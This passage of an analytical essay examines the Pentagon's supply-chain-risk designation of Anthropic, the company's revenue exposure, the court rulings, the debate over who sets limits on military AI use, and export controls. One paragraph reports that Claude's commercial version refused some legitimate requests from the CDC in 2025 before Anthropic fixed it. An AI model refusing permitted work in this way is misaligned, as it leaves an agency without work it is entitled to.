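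For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Hegseth's wider boycott is unlawful. Government lawyers had already largely disowned it. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

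The July 2025 agreement could pay Anthropic an average of at most $100 million a year. The first two revenue figures in this table come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and the third is four times the quarterly revenue that Nolan reports.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate | Largest possible share from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $4 billion | 2.5% |
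| January 2026 | Over $9 billion | 1.1% |
| July to September 2026 | $68 billion | 0.15% |

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, but Lockheed Martin could not afford to lose the US government as a customer. Lockheed gets roughly three-quarters of its sales from the US government and most of the rest from foreign governments, which need Washington's permission to buy. A defence contractor can turn down a single project, as Boeing did in 2019 when it chose not to bid for the Air Force's new ballistic missile. But a company like Lockheed would probably not survive a ban on all its government work, so it could hardly have answered Hegseth's ultimatum as Amodei did.

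The contract was only a small part of what Anthropic was risking, however. A supplier that refuses a government's terms can lose

loss = D + I

where D is the government's own purchases and I is the sales to other customers that the government can prevent. For Lockheed, D alone is most of the business. For Anthropic, D was small but I was potentially large, because many of its corporate customers also work for the Pentagon.

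Anthropic told Lin's court that the full restrictions could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

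Anthropic was asking a judge to stop the harm, so it had an interest in making the harm look large. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had kept growing. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, up roughly 1,200 percent on a year earlier. But Lin had blocked the broadest restrictions after only four weeks, so it is unclear from this growth whether Anthropic would have withstood them. The company's survival may have depended on the courts as well as its customers.

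### Powers that other customers lack

Lin accepted that the Pentagon, like any company, was free to buy from somebody else if it disliked a supplier's terms. She distinguished this contractual power from the government's sovereign power. An ordinary customer cannot ban a supplier from all federal work or order other companies to stop trading with it. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment similarly notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law.

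The government had not paid for Claude's development, did not own the model and bought little of it, so it relied on its regulatory powers. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take the product on the government's terms, or to use the designation to damage the company's sales to everyone else. These threats were compatible as bargaining tactics, although the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger.

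Anthropic expects such pressure to continue. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns in its share prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and lists nationalisation among the political risks.

The Pentagon also had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal to provide it with AI within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI had apparently obtained some conditions that the Pentagon could accept, since Amodei told his staff that the protections in the deal were "safety theater". Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the government. Having many customers made it easier for Anthropic to refuse, but its refusal did less harm to the Pentagon because AI companies compete with one another.

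Even so, the government had difficulty giving up Anthropic's models. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the Pentagon's Maven targeting system was using Claude. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had just written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, White House officials discussed working with the company on the model. News reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

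These contacts are good evidence that officials valued the models, but weaker evidence that they could not manage without them. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude. It would need far longer to replace a fighter aircraft, so it depended much less on Anthropic than it does on an aircraft maker.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, agreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders cannot then be sure how they may use it.

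Michael gave two examples of this uncertainty. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Later, while talking to a software supplier, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

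A third incident supports the officials' argument better. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nobody suggested that it intended the refusals. But this time the model itself had stopped an agency from doing its work, and no contract clause could have prevented that.

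Amodei defended the limits partly by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare safely, which its developer is well placed to judge. His argument about surveillance was more political. AI makes it practical to analyse data about Americans on a scale that lawmakers did not foresee, so he thought a promise to obey existing law offered too little protection. Officials could reply that Congress should then change the law, since voters can remove legislators but have no say in Anthropic's terms of use.

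Many critics of the designation object mainly to the punishment. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called it "plain old bullying" and said that nobody seriously expected sabotage. Michael's own memo supports the claim of retaliation, because he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for the increased risk. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

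The opposing concern is whether judges should decide which suppliers the armed forces can trust. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao doubted at a hearing in May that they could lawfully second-guess Hegseth.

The officials' view of the contract is compatible with the critics' view of the response. The Pentagon has good reason not to buy software whose maker limits its lawful use, and it can avoid doing so by excluding Claude from its own systems. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors did nothing more to protect those systems, so it is much harder to defend as a security measure.

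### Whether AI is becoming a defence market

Anthropic's government work has some features of a defence market. The company has a security clearance and a separate model, Claude Gov, for national security users, and officials test each version before installing it. In August 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of the US government. But Claude Gov is a version of a product that Anthropic developed for general use. The Pentagon's agreement paid for integrating AI into the Pentagon's work, while the F-22 would not have existed without Pentagon money.

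Defence revenue would also have had to grow very fast to keep up with commercial sales. When Anthropic signed the contract, it could have provided 2.5 percent of the company's revenue. To provide the same share in the third quarter of 2026, defence would have had to bring in $1.7 billion a year. Federal spending on AI is rising, but a supplier's defence sales can grow quickly and still become a smaller part of its business, as happened to chip makers in the 1960s.

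The Pentagon's influence over Anthropic extends beyond their direct contracts, however. Defence contractors build Claude into products for the armed forces and use it to write software, so some of Anthropic's commercial revenue also depends on military spending. If the "multiple billions" estimate in Anthropic's court filing was reasonable, the government could affect far more of the company's revenue than the contract alone provides.

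The dispute could also make companies less willing to do defence work. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" and feared similar treatment. Earlier security restrictions deterred Intel in the 1980s and many firms that received wartime secrecy orders. OpenAI's immediate deal suggests that the largest AI companies have not been deterred. Smaller ones, which could not afford two lawsuits against the government, might be more cautious.

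### Customers abroad

The designation restricted the Pentagon's use of Claude but left foreign customers free to buy it, whereas the F-22 ban reserved the aircraft for the American armed forces. The "all lawful uses" clause also concerned only what the Pentagon could do with Claude. The dispute therefore provides no direct evidence on whether military contracts slow the spread of AI to other countries.

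Anthropic had resisted the Pentagon's contract terms for months, but it obeyed the Commerce Department's June 2026 export order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors such restrictions could return. A firm with many customers can refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it has to obey an export order unless a court suspends it.

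Nobody yet knows whether the Pentagon will try to use its AI contracts to limit foreign sales, as it limited publication in its chip programme. It would have more leverage to do so if it paid for models that had no civilian use. The 2025 contracts gave it little leverage over companies whose models were already on sale around the world.
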